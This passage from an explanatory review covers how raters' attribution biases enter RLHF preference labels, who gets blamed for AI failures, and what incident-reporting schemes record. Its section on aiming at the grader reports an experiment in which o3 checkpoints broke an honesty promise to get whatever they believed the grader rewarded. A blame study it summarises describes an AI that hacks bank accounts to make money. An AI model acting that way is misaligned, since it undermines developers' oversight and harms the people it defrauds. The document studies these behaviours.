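(*r*_A − *c*) − (*r*_B − *c*) = *r*_A − *r*_B

If a rater marks down two answers equally because AI wrote them, the penalties cancel out and the chance of preferring either one doesn't change. A rater who is convinced that all AI systems are permanently defective can therefore still produce good labels. In training, both answers normally come from AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes raters comparing different AI-generated outputs. A rater who despises both answers might read neither properly and choose at random, but that would only add noise, without favouring either answer.

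The penalty does remain in absolute scores. If caseworkers give AI letters a 3 out of 5 when they would give the same letters from a clerk a 4, the AI system will look worse than the clerks and may fail a test that requires an average of 3.5. Scores and comparisons also may not measure the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both for the same answers and found that up to 60% of the feedback could imply a different preference depending on the method.

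### Comparing human with AI text

The penalty also remains when a person's text is compared with an AI's, because it then lowers the rating of only one text. Two experiments allow an estimate of its size. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had online workers compare human and AI texts in three writing tasks. In both experiments, some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

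| Judges and task | AI text chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Implied penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 |
| People, rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 |
| People, summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 |
| People, persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 |
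| 13 AI models, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 0.72 |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the published percentages. Swapping the labels moves the penalty from the AI text to the human one, so the difference in scores changes by twice the penalty. A bonus for text labelled human, like the human favouritism that Zhang and Gosline describe, would produce the same figures. The experiments also don't show why people preferred the human label. Haverals and Martin use "attribution bias" to refer to who wrote a text, not what caused a mistake in it.

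Zhu and colleagues suggest that this preference could affect AI systems trained on human feedback. When both answers come from AI and the raters know it, the AI label can't have that effect because it applies equally to both. But raters might still favour whichever answer *sounds* more human.

The result for AI judges matters because developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. Haverals and Martin suspect that the models picked up the preference from human culture during training, perhaps partly through preference labels, but they didn't test this.

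### A penalty for visible mistakes

Suppose an AI system drafts two letters to the same claimant. Letter A explains the award better than letter B but is dated 31 June. Even allowing for the impossible date, A is better by 0.5, so a fair rater would prefer it 62% of the time. Another rater sees the date, concludes that the system is incompetent, and takes a further 0.4 off letter A. That reduces A's lead to 0.1 and the chance of preferring it to about 52%.

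The bias does not cancel out here, because letter B has no silly date. The rater may believe that the same defective system wrote both letters, but that belief lowers only the score of the letter whose date prompted it.

The 0.4 penalty is invented, though it falls within the table's range of penalties for an AI label. No one has measured how much raters deduct because they think a mistake comes from a deep defect, beyond what the mistake itself deserves.

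The opposite problem is better documented: raters deduct too little for mistakes that are hard to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to score AI answers from 1 to 5 and another group to mark which kinds of error each answer contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because raters have to look up a false statement to catch it, while a refusal is obvious.

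The workers also missed most of the factual errors. They found errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers, who checked a sample carefully, found them in 20.3%. When the models were told to sound authoritative, the workers' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. Today's models make fewer such mistakes than the outdated ones in that study, but the mistakes that remain are probably harder for raters to spot.

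Hosking and colleagues also found something close to the example's inference from a silly date to a deep defect. Some of the answers they showed workers were replies to a different question, which made them irrelevant but no less true. The workers marked these answers as containing more factual errors. The researchers suspect that people decide from a first impression that an answer is bad, then assume it is bad in other ways too. However, the study asked workers only about the answers and didn't ask what they thought of the system behind them.

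Visible evidence can also make the same mistake seem worse. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people judged errors in image descriptions with and without the image. They considered a wrong colour or type of object more serious when they could see the image.

### From the labels to the trained model

A reward model learns from the labels how much each feature of an answer lowers its score. Suppose that a silly date and a misapplied second-job rule each make a letter 0.5 worse, and that raters always notice the date but notice the misapplied rule only one time in five. Hosking and colleagues' workers caught factual errors at about that rate, if everything they marked was a real error. The reward model will learn to deduct 0.5 for the date and roughly 0.1 for the rule. If raters also take off 0.4 for another defect they infer from the date, the model will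 learn to deduct 0.9 for the date.

In this example, visibility alone accounts for half of the final difference between the two penalties, and attribution accounts for the other half. So even raters with no attribution bias would train the reward model to penalise the date error more than the money error. A developer who finds that a reward model penalises conspicuous slips too heavily can't conclude from this that the raters were attributing them to lasting defects.

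Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate what happens when only some labels shift. They suspect that people who label distressing material for long periods come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, but their equations apply to any shift in a consistent direction. If a fraction *f* of the labels come from affected raters, whose chance of preferring A changes by *δ*, the overall chance changes by *f* × *δ*. In the example of the two letters, if half of the raters took the silly date as a sign of a deep defect, letter A would win about 57% of the time, and the reward model would learn a lead of about 0.3 instead of 0.5.

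Collecting more labels doesn't remove such a shift. Random mistakes by different raters tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared belief shifts all the labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking the reward model against labels held back from its training doesn't reveal the problem either, because the same kind of rater produced those labels. A reward model that had learned to give too much weight to silly dates would match them closely.

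The next stage, in which the language model learns to write high-scoring answers, can magnify the shift. A penalty of strength *λ* discourages the model from straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*r* ÷ *λ*)

With *λ* = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds of writing letter A rather than letter B by about 148, while a lead of 0.1 multiplies them by only about 2.7. A modest drop in how often raters choose the better letter, from 62% to 52%, therefore removes nearly all of the pressure towards it. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the actual change depends on the method and on the other answers the model could give.

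A uniform penalty cancels a second time in the formula, because subtracting *c* from the reward of every possible answer leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Absolute scores that are all too low by the same amount can therefore mislead people who compare an AI system with human staff, but they wouldn't by themselves change what the system learns to write.

### When a model aims at the grader

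A model trained on flawed labels might only pick up a few bad habits, but it would be more serious if it learned to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

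A model that optimises for its grader's reward behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore set the grader and the developers in conflict. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

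| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did whatever it believed the grader rewarded, and its behaviour depended on that belief far more than the earlier version's did. The model often stated this choice in its reasoning. On a set of coding-style tasks, its tendency to favour the grader over users or developers also rose during training.

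Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model, if trained with a flawed grader, will pursue what looks correct over what is correct. If raters punish silly date errors heavily and usually miss misapplied rules, a model that has learned this gains more from proofreading its dates than from checking the rule. The experiments don't show this happening. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, not a reward model trained on human labels, and OpenAI's released models also undergo safety training. But the researchers' definition of a grader includes reward models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the same danger in human feedback generally, where unreliable judgements reward behaviour that only looks good.

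### Early mistakes in long conversations

Many preference labels come from conversations with several turns, where a rater has already seen the system make mistakes. A rater who sees a chatbot make an arithmetic error on the first turn and attributes it to a lasting defect might read its later responses with suspicion.

Whether this affects the labels depends on what the rater is comparing. In the dataset that preceded the experiment described below, participants compared up to four models on the first turn and continued with the one they rated highest. On each later turn, they rated two answers from that model. A general bias against the model would cancel out in these later comparisons because it applies to both answers. But if one answer includes a calculation and the other avoids it, a rater who has decided that the model can't do arithmetic may mark down only the answer with the calculation,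 even if it is right. Enough labels like that would teach a model to avoid calculations. This is a deduction from how labelling works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, come closest to measuring the effect of early failures, though only by accident. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four anonymous models side by side and then rate each conversation from 0 to 100. Sometimes a model produced an error message instead of an answer, usually because no processor was free to run it. One of the messages gave this reason. This cause was outside the model and temporary.

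An error on the first turn lowered the conversation's rating by 55 points, from an average of about 61. An error on a later turn lowered it by 8 points, and from the third turn on the effect was negligible. When participants ranked the four models, a first-turn error cut the odds of choosing the affected model by about 95%, while later errors had no clear effect.

Participants were rating the conversation, and after a first-turn error there may have been no conversation to rate. The researchers call such errors "complete failure" and later ones "partial degradation". They didn't ask participants what had caused the error messages, so the low ratings don't establish correspondence bias, which here would mean blaming the model for a shortage of processors. The result does show that equipment faults can lower a model's ratings in preference data, whatever the raters think. Kirk and colleagues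 corrected for this in their analysis, but a developer who didn't record the errors couldn't.

Early mistakes can also raise later ratings. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online participants train a virtual dog to walk to a target without crossing certain squares. They rewarded or punished each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, then always passably in the third. Participants were apparently rewarding improvement. The same first step of the third round received average feedback of 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

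The two effects need not conflict. People expect dogs to learn, so a trainer has reason to reward a dog's improvement. Raters who share the common belief that AI can't learn from its mistakes may have less reason to reward improvement in a model. A contrast effect also appeared in the *PRISM-X* data, where a model's rating rose by about 1.7 points for each rival that failed on its first turn.

### The nearest evidence on blame and labels

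Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people assign blame between AI systems. In their naval game, 26 people divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI advised on attack and another on defence, and participants learned the final score only after up to seven decisions. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a bad result. They tended to blame one of the two advisers, and in the next game they changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

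The sample is small, and nobody in the study compared two AI outputs. Still, raters who judge long tasks by AI agents face a similar problem. If an agent books the wrong flight after 30 steps, a rater asked which step was at fault could easily penalise the wrong one, and training would then discourage a step that was fine.

There is also evidence that raters' beliefs about AI affect the labels they produce. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, and those with a less favourable view were more accurate overall. The comparison covers fewer than half of the annotators, because the rest hadn't answered the questions about attitudes. The finding is also a reason not to assume that bias always runs against AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists automation bias, the tendency to assume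 that a machine's answer is correct, among the main risks when people supervise AI systems. A rater could show both biases, trusting an AI until it makes an obvious mistake and then trusting it too little.

Developers know of many other biases in preference data. Shah and colleagues discuss raters' preference for longer answers, which may get worse when tired raters assume that longer is better. They also mention that raters give too much weight to what they read first or last, and that they prefer answers that match their own opinions, which may teach models to flatter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a preference for fluent but wrong answers and a gradual drift in raters' standards. Neither list includes a tendency to infer lasting defects from mistakes, though Shah and colleagues say theirs is not exhaustive.

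In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets of human feedback leaned in particular directions instead of being random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed, but not yet run, an audit for the bias they suspect. They would give models 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and the border between emotional support and refusal, and measure whether the answers become unusually comforting on the distressing topics. They acknowledge that finding this pattern wouldn't prove that the raters had caused it. Proving that would take records of individual raters or a controlled experiment, as would proving that attribution bias affects the labels.

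### When the extra penalty is justified

A developer may want raters to be harsh on mistakes that will recur. Toles and colleagues found that a model with a false belief about wire transfers could get one mortgage applicant after another wrong, which does far more damage than a single slip. If the date of 31 June comes from a lasting fault, a rater who deducts an extra 0.4 seems to be helping the developer.

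The problem with this argument is that training already accounts for recurrence, because a model loses points for a mistake in proportion to how often it makes it. A rater who also penalises expected recurrence in each label counts it twice. The extra penalty makes more sense when people use ratings to judge a whole system from a few examples. A manager who reads ten letters before approving a system that will write ten thousand should ask whether the silly date will come back.

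A better defence is that a visible mistake can be evidence about the rest of the same answer. Raters can't check everything, and a letter with an impossible date may be more likely to contain a wrong sum. If so, raters are right to mark the letter down by more than the date alone deserves, and the developer would want the reward model to learn this. How much more depends on how often the two kinds of mistake occur together, which a developer could measure by checking a sample of letters thoroughly. The right deduction would also change during training, because once the model had learned to get its dates right, a correct date would be little evidence about the sum.

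## Who is blamed for AI failures, and what do incident reports record?

Writers of incident reports have to say what went wrong, and readers often take their explanation as a verdict on who is to blame. People often blame an AI less than a person who did the same thing, but they forgive it less readily for accidents, so neither consistently gets more blame. The people and companies around the AI can also take much of the blame. The idea that these habits distort incident reports is still only a hypothesis.

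Some results conflict because researchers asked different questions. Suppose the benefits office's AI system sends out a letter with the wrong figure after a manager switched it on without testing it. The system caused the error, but the manager deserves much of the blame. Whether using AI for such letters is permissible is a separate question, and so is who should pay the claimant the missing £71. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility.

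### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, 2021) describes experiments in which 5,904 people read short stories about something going wrong, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or an alert system failing to warn a coastal town of a tsunami. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read about either a human or a machine. Readers forgave humans more readily than machines for accidents, especially when someone got hurt.

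In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo describes a statistical model of these judgements. It predicts how morally wrong people think an action is from how harmful and how intentional they think it is. For machines, wrongness rose almost entirely with harm. For humans, it rose with harm multiplied by intention, so a harmful act seemed very wrong only if it also seemed deliberate. With invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, the two rules might look like this:

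machine's wrongness = 0.6 × harm

human's wrongness = 0.1 × harm × intention

An accident with a harm of 8 and an intention of 1 then scores 4.8 for a machine and 0.8 for a human. If the same harm looks deliberate, with an intention of 9, the machine's score stays at 4.8 but the human's rises to 7.2. This would also explain a result in slides published by ANITI (2022), the Toulouse institute where Hidalgo works. People judged humans slightly more harshly than machines in stories about unfairness, perhaps because they suspected the humans of being unfair on purpose.

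The model relates ratings to one another, so it can't show which judgement came first. Someone who already condemns an act may then rate it as more harmful or more deliberate. People may also judge a machine harshly for an accident without believing it has a lasting defect. They may not accept "it didn't mean to" as an excuse for a machine, because they don't expect machines to mean anything.

### One driver or two

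Experiments on vehicle accidents seem to contradict each other. In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (Hong, Wang and Lanz, 2020), 284 people read about an accident involving a self-driving or human-driven car and said how responsible the driver was. They blamed the AI driver more than the human one, and blamed drivers more when the victim died. The driver's sex made no significant difference. Hong and colleagues attribute the extra blame to people seeing AI as unlike themselves.

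*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found that a machine could receive less blame than a human when the two shared control of a car. In the study's scenarios, either the human or the machine drives, and the other is supposed to step in if the driver makes a mistake. A pedestrian dies either because the standby driver wrongly takes over and swerves into them, or because the main driver keeps heading towards them and the standby driver does nothing.

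When only the standby driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver heavily, whether it was a human or a machine. The published results imply blame scores of 78 to 86 out of 100 in the first two studies, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. But when both drivers had failed, people blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows the scores from the second study, some of them calculated from the published estimates.

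| Who was driving when both failed | Blame on the human | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with a machine on standby | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with a human on standby | 70.2 | 59.5 |

A machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian scored 75.6, so people blamed it less when there was also a human driver to blame. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, which suggests that the lower blame didn't come from thinking the machine was less able. Awad and colleagues calculated the machine's score by averaging the ratings of the car and the company that made it.

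Part of the conflict therefore comes from what people were comparing. Hong and colleagues' participants judged a single driver, while Awad and colleagues' participants gave the machine less blame only when it shared a failure with a human. This doesn't explain why Hong and colleagues found extra blame for an AI driver, while Awad and colleagues found no difference between human and machine drivers when only one had made a mistake. The wording of the questions doesn't fully explain the conflict either, because Awad and colleagues asked about both blame and causal responsibility and found no significant difference between the answers.

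Asking people whether a harm is permissible can produce a different result from asking who is to blame. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) cites research in which people considered harm to a pedestrian more permissible from an automated vehicle than from themselves driving an ordinary car. Someone could believe that and still blame the automated vehicle's maker for the harm. The comparison is also weak evidence of how people judge other human drivers, because they may set stricter standards for their own driving than for a stranger's.

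### Blaming the company

Srinivasan and Abi's experiments measured what people thought of a company after either an algorithm or an employee had made a mistake. In one, 403 people read about an investment firm, and in half of the stories it had lost its customers' money. Participants thought better of the firm if an algorithm was at fault (a rating of 4.55) than if a manager was (3.63). When nothing had gone wrong, ratings did not differ significantly between firms that used algorithms (5.55) and firms that used employees (5.31).

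The leniency extended to behaviour. In another experiment, 157 participants read about an electronics retailer that had offended people with a Covid-19 fundraising advert mentioning a "Chinese virus". They could donate part of their $1.50 fee to the World Health Organization through the retailer. Participants gave an average of 21 cents when told that algorithms had designed the advert and 8 cents when told that managers had.

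However, participants who had read about algorithms still gave an average of 5.81 out of 7 when asked how far a human at the retailer had caused the error, compared with 6.29 among those who had read about managers. People can evidently accept that an algorithm was involved and still think a person helped cause the error.

The company lost this advantage when the algorithm seemed more human. In one experiment, some participants read that the investment firm's algorithm was named Charles. In another, about offensive posts on Twitter, some read that the site used machine learning algorithms, which learn from past data.

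| Opinion of the company after an error | Employee | Ordinary algorithm | Humanlike or learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses (algorithm named Charles) | 3.63 | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| Offensive posts (machine learning) | 4.20 | 4.76 | 4.21 |

Reich and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if its name included "machine learning". A company that says its system learns may therefore gain customers' trust before a mistake but lose their leniency afterwards. Nobody has tested both effects in the same experiment.

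The type of task also affects how people judge an organisation for an algorithm's mistake. Srinivasan and Abi told 400 people that a university had wrongly rejected hundreds of Asian American applicants. People thought better of the university when an algorithm, rather than employees, had made a mistake about test scores (4.46 against 3.99), but worse of it when the mistake was in judging personality (3.76 against 4.28).

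Srinivasan and Abi attribute the leniency to mind perception. People think an algorithm is less able to think and plan than an employee, so they hold it less responsible and are less critical of the company. The researchers tested this explanation with 251 people, who read about a cruise control fault that had led Fiat Chrysler to recall 4.8 million vehicles. Opinions of the company were 0.42 points higher when an algorithm had made the mistake. But the published coefficients imply that the proposed chain from perceived mind to responsibility to opinion accounts for only about 0.13 of those points, so most of the leniency must have another source. For example, customers may see an employee's mistake as evidence of how the company trains its staff, but an algorithm's mistake as a technical accident.

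These results don't necessarily contradict those from the hotel check-in, where people held the firm slightly more responsible for a robot's failure than for an employee's. Holding a company responsible isn't the same as thinking badly of it. The hotel robot was also humanoid, which may matter because people stopped being lenient towards the investment firm once its algorithm had a name. In line with the hotel result, Hidalgo reports that people tend to place responsibility higher up the chain of command when an organisation delegates work to AI.

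### Sharing out the blame

People who think an AI has a mind blame the AI itself more. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, they gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

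That result was only a correlation, so Joo ran two experiments in which some participants read about an AI with human traits, such as a name and a hobby. In one, 163 people rated each party's fault on a separate scale. They blamed the AI more if it had human traits, but they didn't blame anyone else less. In the other, 101 people again had to divide 100% of the blame. When the AI had human traits, its share rose and the company's fell. Both changes were statistically significant only because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction.

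When shares of blame must add up to 100%, any increase in the AI's share reduces someone else's. This may explain some of the apparent shift of blame away from the company, as Joo partly acknowledges. The AI also received a smaller share than the company throughout. In the experiment with separate scales, giving the AI human traits didn't change how much people liked or trusted it, so people can blame an AI more without trusting it less.

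### Swapping the user and the AI

In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a user told an AI to make money, the AI hacked bank accounts, and people blamed the AI more than the user. Because the AI and the user had done different things, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran another experiment with the roles swapped, in which an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. They also swapped the roles in a second story, in which one party explicitly ordered the hacking and the other carried it out.

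| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Only asked for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

In all four roles, people blamed the human more than the AI, by 20 to 40 points out of 100. They also saw the human as more of a cause, though by smaller margins.

Only part of the gap comes from what people think about AI. Swapping the roles also changed each agent's partner. Readers may assume that an AI will obey an illegal order that a person could refuse, which makes the human who gives the order look more responsible. The participants who judged the original stories were also different from those who judged the swapped ones.

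People seem to blame an AI more when it acts autonomously, but only up to a point. Participants put the AI's blame at 47 when it followed an order to hack and 74 when it chose the method itself. They blamed it no more when it had also chosen the goal, in a story where it wanted money to increase its influence over society. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human when the robot seemed autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings when it didn't.

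Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the stories. In one, the developer had discovered that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had never run the security tests. Participants judged the two developers about equally. Mentioning the developer barely changed judgements of the AI. It reduced the blame on the user, although one of the new stories also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised.

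In a final experiment, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Participants rated everyone separately, so blaming one party more didn't automatically lower another's score, as it may have in Joo's studies.

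An incident report form with separate lines for the model, the software tools and the developer might lead people to blame the user less than a form with a single line for "AI system". But the evidence so far comes from people who read stories about bank fraud and didn't fill in any forms.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, a person working with it can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person may have had little control over what happened.

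One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. The official inquiry found deeper problems in how people ran the plant, but it too stressed that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

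Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback the pilots got from the aircraft's systems, their training and their response. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

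Elish points out that the rules for certifying an autopilot can make the pilot look like the only possible cause of an accident. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so an accident that results from the handover doesn't count as a malfunction. A benefits office could make the same mistake by counting its AI system as working whenever a caseworker had a chance to check the letter.

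Elish makes a similar argument about the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the first two months after the crash, much of the press coverage focused on the safety driver, who was looking down shortly before it happened. US investigators then described in a preliminary report how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the death. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

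Operators did make mistakes in all three cases, so there was some basis for blaming them. However, people treated those mistakes as a full explanation, even though the system's design had made them much more likely. This resembles correspondence bias, but directed at the person rather than the machine. An observer who sees an operator press the wrong button but doesn't see the misleading gauge will underestimate the gauge's part in the accident.

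Elish also gives a case where the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give six patients massive overdoses. The machine led technicians to believe that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The press reported a "computer mistake". Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. On Elish's account, operators are most at risk of blame straight after a dramatic accident that they seem to have had a chance to prevent.

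Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame. Awad and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that the shift is real, because only the type of driver changed between their stories. But the shift occurred only when both drivers had failed, so the human had made a mistake too.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse situation, in which a human makes a mistake and an AI corrects it. They showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician made either two mistakes or none. An AI assistant or a reference book helped catch any mistakes, so the scan always succeeded. The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier study in which 157 people dealt with an academic adviser.

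The expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including trust and willingness to see that person again. When the team included an AI, these mistakes had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the team as a whole. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the mistakes reduced trust in the expert more than trust in the AI. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive AI errors more readily than human ones. The results do suggest that people can blame one member of a team without losing trust in the other, at least when they can see who made the mistake.

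### Using blame to find the fault

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that institutions should treat public blame of AI as information about what failed. They accept that an AI system can't be morally responsible and that companies can use it to avoid responsibility. But they think dismissing the blame as scapegoating wastes evidence. When many people blame an AI, something has usually violated their expectations, and their complaints may help identify it.

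They divide complaints into three groups and suggest a response to each.

| Kind of complaint | Example | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "The system just did it" | Nobody explained how the system works |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | People lack the power to overrule it |
| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | The outcome broke a moral or safety norm |

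Killoran and Park apply this thinking to a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who died claim that its nH Predict algorithm wrongly denied care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth says the algorithm only guided its staff, who made every decision. It is more useful to find out who chose the system, what they knew about its errors and whether staff could overrule it, because asking whether the algorithm is to blame doesn't settle this dispute.

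The proposal is an opinion article and includes no test of whether the categories lead investigators to the right cause. Complaints are good evidence that people felt confused or powerless, but much weaker evidence of why an output was wrong. A claimant who says that "something must be wrong inside the algorithm" may have no information about the algorithm, and the real fault may be a blurred payslip. As with preference labels, collecting more complaints wouldn't correct a mistake that most people share. An office could still use complaints to decide which cases to investigate, as long as it didn't decide the cause by how many complaints named it.

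Complaints can also miss faults. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, people blamed a machine less for the same action when a human had also failed. An institution that investigated only the systems people complained about might therefore overlook an AI that regularly fails alongside its operators.

### What goes into an incident report

To rerun a failed case, an investigator needs to know the system's version, input and settings, what the operator did, and whether anyone has already reproduced the error. Existing reporting schemes collect only some of this information.

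The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures and harms, compiled by its editors mainly from news reports. Each entry gives a date and a short description, and lists the system's alleged developer, its alleged user and the people it allegedly harmed. Any explanation of the cause usually comes from the journalists. For some incidents, annotators have also classified the technical failure, distinguishing known failures from potential ones. This distinction is valuable because news reports rarely contain enough evidence to establish why a system failed. But if journalists focus on the person closest to the failure, as they did at Three Mile Island, the database entries can reflect that emphasis.

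In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting one because the system switched itself off a moment earlier. The original form had fields for the hardware and software versions, the type of operator, the road and weather conditions, the vehicle's speed and movement, and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for. It also had space for a written account.

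That form had no separate field for the cause of the crash, so companies did not have to name one before anyone had investigated, but any explanation could only go in the written account. Companies could ask the agency to keep that account and the software version confidential, so outside researchers might see neither.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that the law classes as high-risk, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents, such as deaths. The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but shorter for deaths and some other cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate.

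| Information | AI Incident Database | US crash form (2021) | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | No standard field | Yes, but may be confidential | Not specified |
| Input or conditions | Only if the news report mentions them | Road, weather and lighting | Not specified |
| Settings | Only if the news report mentions them | Whether the system was active | Not specified |
| Operator's actions | Only if the news report mentions them | In the written account | Not specified |
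| Reproducing the error | No standard field | No separate field | Not specified, but limits on altering the system |

The article doesn't list these details, although guidance and official forms can add them. It does require that, until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what went wrong. Otherwise, a company could immediately replace the model and make it impossible to find out whether the same input still produced the same error.

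The EU rule also makes attribution part of the decision to report. For example, if an AI system recommends the wrong dose and a nurse administers it, a provider that blames only the nurse may decide there is no incident to report. The rule covers both direct and indirect causes, which should prevent some of these omissions. However, the provider makes the first judgement and has a financial interest in the outcome.

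That interest makes it difficult to detect attribution bias in the reports. A carmaker that writes "the driver failed to take over" may sincerely overestimate the driver's control or may be protecting itself from a lawsuit. Reports of AI and human errors also concern different events, so a difference in wording could reflect a real difference in causes.

The categories on a form can also distort incident reports. Elish writes that in 1974 the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer objected to the label "pilot error" because it didn't explain why an accident had happened. He wanted categories such as an error induced by the aircraft's design. "AI error" has the same weakness, since it can refer to a false belief about second jobs, an unlucky random draw or a correct reading of the wrong document.

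The experiments give reasons to expect two kinds of mistake in incident reports. Someone who believes that machines don't change may record a passing AI error as a lasting defect, even while holding the machine less responsible than they would a person. Someone who sees a caseworker approve the wrong letter may instead record "staff error" and leave a real defect in the AI system uncorrected. Neither prediction comes from incident reports, so the effect on reports remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving investigators identical evidence about a wrong letter, changing only the source label, and comparing how often they recorded a lasting fault under each label.

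## How can human feedback be corrected for attribution bias?

Developers can measure attribution bias in human feedback and partly correct for it, but nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure. Experiments support some of the steps below, and the others follow from how ratings work.

1. Ask raters separately how bad an output is, how likely its mistake is to recur and what caused it. This step rests on reasoning. Researchers have asked all three questions, but not to see whether separating them improves ratings.
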